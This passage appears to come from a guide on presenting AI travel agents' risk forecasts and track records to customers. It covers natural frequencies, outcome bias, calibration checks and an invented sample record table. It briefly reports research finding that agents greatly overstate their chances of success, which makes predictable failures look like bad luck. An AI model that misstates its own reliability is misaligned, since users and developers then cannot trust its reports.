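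On their first ten trips, 82% of travellers using the moderate agent will catch every flight, compared with 66% of those using the risk-neutral agent. Two-thirds of the risk-neutral agent's customers will know it only as an agent that saves them time at the airport and has never failed, while the other third may think worse of it than its record warrants. If customers see the record only once, when they sign up, their own ten trips will probably influence them more. The developer could show them the record again when the agent proposes a risky connection.

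Readers have trouble with percentages mainly when they have to combine several of them. Suppose the moderate agent marks as risky 75% of the trips that end in a missed flight and 10% of those that don't. A traveller who sees the mark may conclude that she has a 75% chance of missing her flight. The same facts are much easier to follow as counts. Out of 1,000 travellers, 20 miss their flights, and the agent marks 15 of those trips. It also marks 98 of the other 980 trips. So only 15 of the 113 marked trips, or 13%, end in a missed flight.

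Counts like these are called natural frequencies. In experiments by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, people solved such problems more often with natural frequencies than with percentages. The format matters less for a single rate, although "20 in 1,000" and "5 in 1,000" are easier to compare than "1 in 50" and "1 in 200" because they share a denominator.

Investment advertisements usually carry a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results. Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha tested the version that American regulators require in advertisements for mutual funds. That warning didn't make people less willing to invest in a fund with high past returns, or lower the returns they expected from it. A blunter warning that high returns generally don't persist seemed to work better.

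The general warning that past performance doesn't guarantee future results is true of every fund and every agent, so it can't help anyone choose between them. A developer should instead say what has changed, for example that the agent has run on a new language model since 12 October and that its track record comes from the old one. Nobody seems to have tested this more specific kind of warning with customers of AI agents.

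### Messages after a bad outcome

A published record describes other people's trips. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that when a user's own trip goes badly, the agent should tell her "This outcome had a 20% chance of happening" and ask whether she still wants it to make such decisions. They argue that her answer would reveal more about her attitude to risk than a rating of the trip would. A one-star rating after a missed connection shows only that she disliked the outcome.

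The message also addresses outcome bias. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should judge a decision by the premises that justified it beforehand, because outcomes are an unreliable test. For a booking, those premises are the available itineraries, their prices and the chance of missing each connection. Stating only "20%" omits most of this. Accepting a 20% risk was foolish if the alternative had a 1% risk and took five minutes longer, but it may have been sensible if the alternative was to travel the next day.

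An agent that asks only after bad outcomes will hear from an unrepresentative group. Suppose 1,000 travellers take a connection with an 8% risk of being missed. About 80 miss it and get the agent's question, and 60 of them, tired and annoyed, ask for safer trips. The other 920 took the same risk, but the agent doesn't ask them. If the developer changes the agent to suit the replies, it will become steadily more cautious, even if most customers were happy with the risk. The developer can correct this by sending the same question to a random sample of travellers who made the connection.

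If a customer wants less risk, the developer can offer her the moderate agent, which already has a record, instead of adjusting the risk-neutral one.

**What the probability refers to.** The figure in the message has to describe the event the traveller cares about. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets out a suitable target. At each step t, the agent's stated confidence cₜ should match the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, given everything the agent has seen so far:

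cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where hₜ is the history up to that step and Y is 1 if the task succeeds. Earlier work often asked for the probability that the current step was correct, which can be high even when the trip as a whole may well fail.

The probability also changes as the trip goes on. The risk of missing a connection might be 8% at booking and 60% once the first plane leaves late. The message should quote the 8%, so that the traveller can judge the agent's choice by what it could have known when it bought the ticket.

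Agents often greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chances before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. After a failure, such an agent would tell its user that the chance of failure had been 23%, when it was really 78%, making a predictable failure look like bad luck.

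The agents' estimates before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, even though they had less information beforehand, but the difference was not always significant. Telling the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports improvements on eight benchmarks from a different method, which trains a simple separate model on signals from the agent's entire run. Because it needs the entire run, this method seems better suited to checking a finished booking than to choosing between two itineraries. For missed connections, the developer would do better to start from airlines' delay figures and correct them with its own record.

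To check an agent's forecasts of a 20% chance of a missed flight, the developer needs the outcomes of all the trips rated at about 20%, including those that went well. One missed flight is not enough to test the forecast, and the agent's messages can't be used either, because it sends them only after bad outcomes. With 100 such trips, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Reducing it to two points takes about 1,500 trips, more than any single customer will ever have.

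An agent can be well calibrated on average and still misstate the risk for particular groups of trips. Suppose that half the trips it rates at a 20% risk of failure really have a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, because the agent ignores the size of the airport. Overall, 20% of these trips fail, so the agent is perfectly calibrated. But three-quarters of the failures come from the riskier half, so most people who read after a failure that it had a 20% chance had actually faced a 30% chance. The developer should therefore check calibration separately for small and large airports, and for any other group large enough to test.

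For a missed connection in Amsterdam, a better message might be: "You missed your connection. When we booked it, we put the risk of missing it at 8%. The next option had a 1% risk and would have arrived 2 hours 10 minutes later. Of the last 500 connections we rated at about 8%, travellers missed 43. Would you prefer the safer option on trips like this?" This shows the traveller how much extra risk the agent took to save her time and how accurate its similar forecasts have been.

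### A one-page record for the three travel agents

The page below applies this evidence to the three agents. The figures are invented but follow the earlier examples. The last column describes people who booked similar trips for themselves and answered a survey.

| | Cautious | Moderate | Risk-neutral | Booked without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 3.2 | Release 3.2 | Release 3.2 | – |
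| Completed trips, 1 March to 31 August 2026 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests passed to staff (missed flights among them) | 240 (3) | 180 (5) | 130 (5) | – |
| Trips still to come | 70 | 60 | 60 | – |
| Missed flights | 20 | 80 | 160 | 50 |
| Missed flights per 1,000 trips (95% range) | 5 (3–8) | 20 (16–25) | 40 (34–47) | 25 (19–33) |
| Average wait at the airport | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h | 1 h 30 min |
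| Average cost of the worst 5% of trips | $90 | $192 | $340 | $230 |
| Longest delay on any trip | 19 hours | 31 hours | 44 hours | Not known |
| Missed flights the agent forecast | 22 | 76 | 118 | – |
| Purchases without permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

*Published 1 October 2026. Covers trips within Europe that cost up to $1,000. An outside auditor looked for 300 randomly chosen card payments in the booking log and found them all.*

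The version and dates come first because people are slow to notice change. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites several studies in which people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy lagged behind its performance. A customer who has used release 3.2 happily for months may keep relying on her old impression after release 3.3 arrives. If the page names the release, the app can at least show her that the figures no longer apply to the agent she is using.

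From the numbers of trips and missed flights, she can see how the developer calculated each rate. The numbers also help her weigh her own experience, since five good trips add almost nothing to a record of 4,000. The rows for trips handed to staff and unfinished trips account for the remaining requests, so an agent can't look better by handing over difficult trips without the page showing it.

Rates per 1,000 use the same denominator in every column, and the ranges show which differences are solid. The cautious agent's range lies well below all the others. The moderate agent's range of 16 to 25 overlaps with the 19 to 33 for people who booked for themselves, so the page doesn't show that the moderate agent is any safer than doing without one. (These ranges treat trips as independent. If storms caused as much grouping as in the earlier example, they would need to be about 1.7 times as wide.)

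Waiting times appear near the missed flights for the same reason that returns and maximum loss appear together in Schwab's table.

Two rows describe bad trips. The cost of the worst 5% is steadier because it averages 200 trips for each agent. The longest delay is easier to picture, but it depends heavily on luck and tends to grow with the number of trips. A few visible errors strongly affected participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, so a developer shouldn't print the longest delay without the rates above it.

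The comparison group gives people a standard other than perfection. A reader who learns that the risk-neutral agent caused 160 missed flights may forget that people who book for themselves miss flights too. The same experiments suggest that a comparison won't persuade everybody, because many participants who had seen the model beat a person still chose the person. Without the comparison, though, they could only have guessed which performed better.

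Anyone who publishes a comparison should also state what was compared. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. Of the errands that both agents attempted, Fo completed 71% and OpenClaw 42%. The range for the difference was 19 to 38 percentage points. The paper discloses that OpenClaw ran as installed, without the researchers' instructions, and that some of its failures came from missing tools rather than poor judgement. A user who could add those tools would expect a smaller gap. For the travel agents, the developer should likewise explain how it matched the survey's trips to its own.

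The forecast row adds up the risks that each agent stated before its trips. The cautious and moderate agents' forecasts were close to the actual numbers. The risk-neutral agent forecast 118 missed flights, but its travellers missed 160, a gap far too large to be luck. If it understates all risks in the same proportion, a risk it states as 20% is actually about 27%, and the developer should correct this before the agent sends anyone a message about bad luck.

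The last row shows no unauthorised purchases in 4,000 trips, but the true rate for each agent could still be as high as about one in 1,300. A developer that has set a firm spending limit should state it next to this row.

The page has no overall score. To compute one, the developer would have to decide how many hours of waiting are worth one missed flight, and the three agents' customers disagree about that.

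Before publishing the page, the developer should test whether people can use it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests that warranted trust should change when whatever makes the system trustworthy changes. So the developer could show one group of volunteers the real page and another group a copy in which the moderate agent's travellers miss three times as many flights, then ask both groups to choose an agent for the same imaginary trips. If the second group picks the moderate agent just as often, the developer needs to redesign the page, even if everyone says the page was clear.
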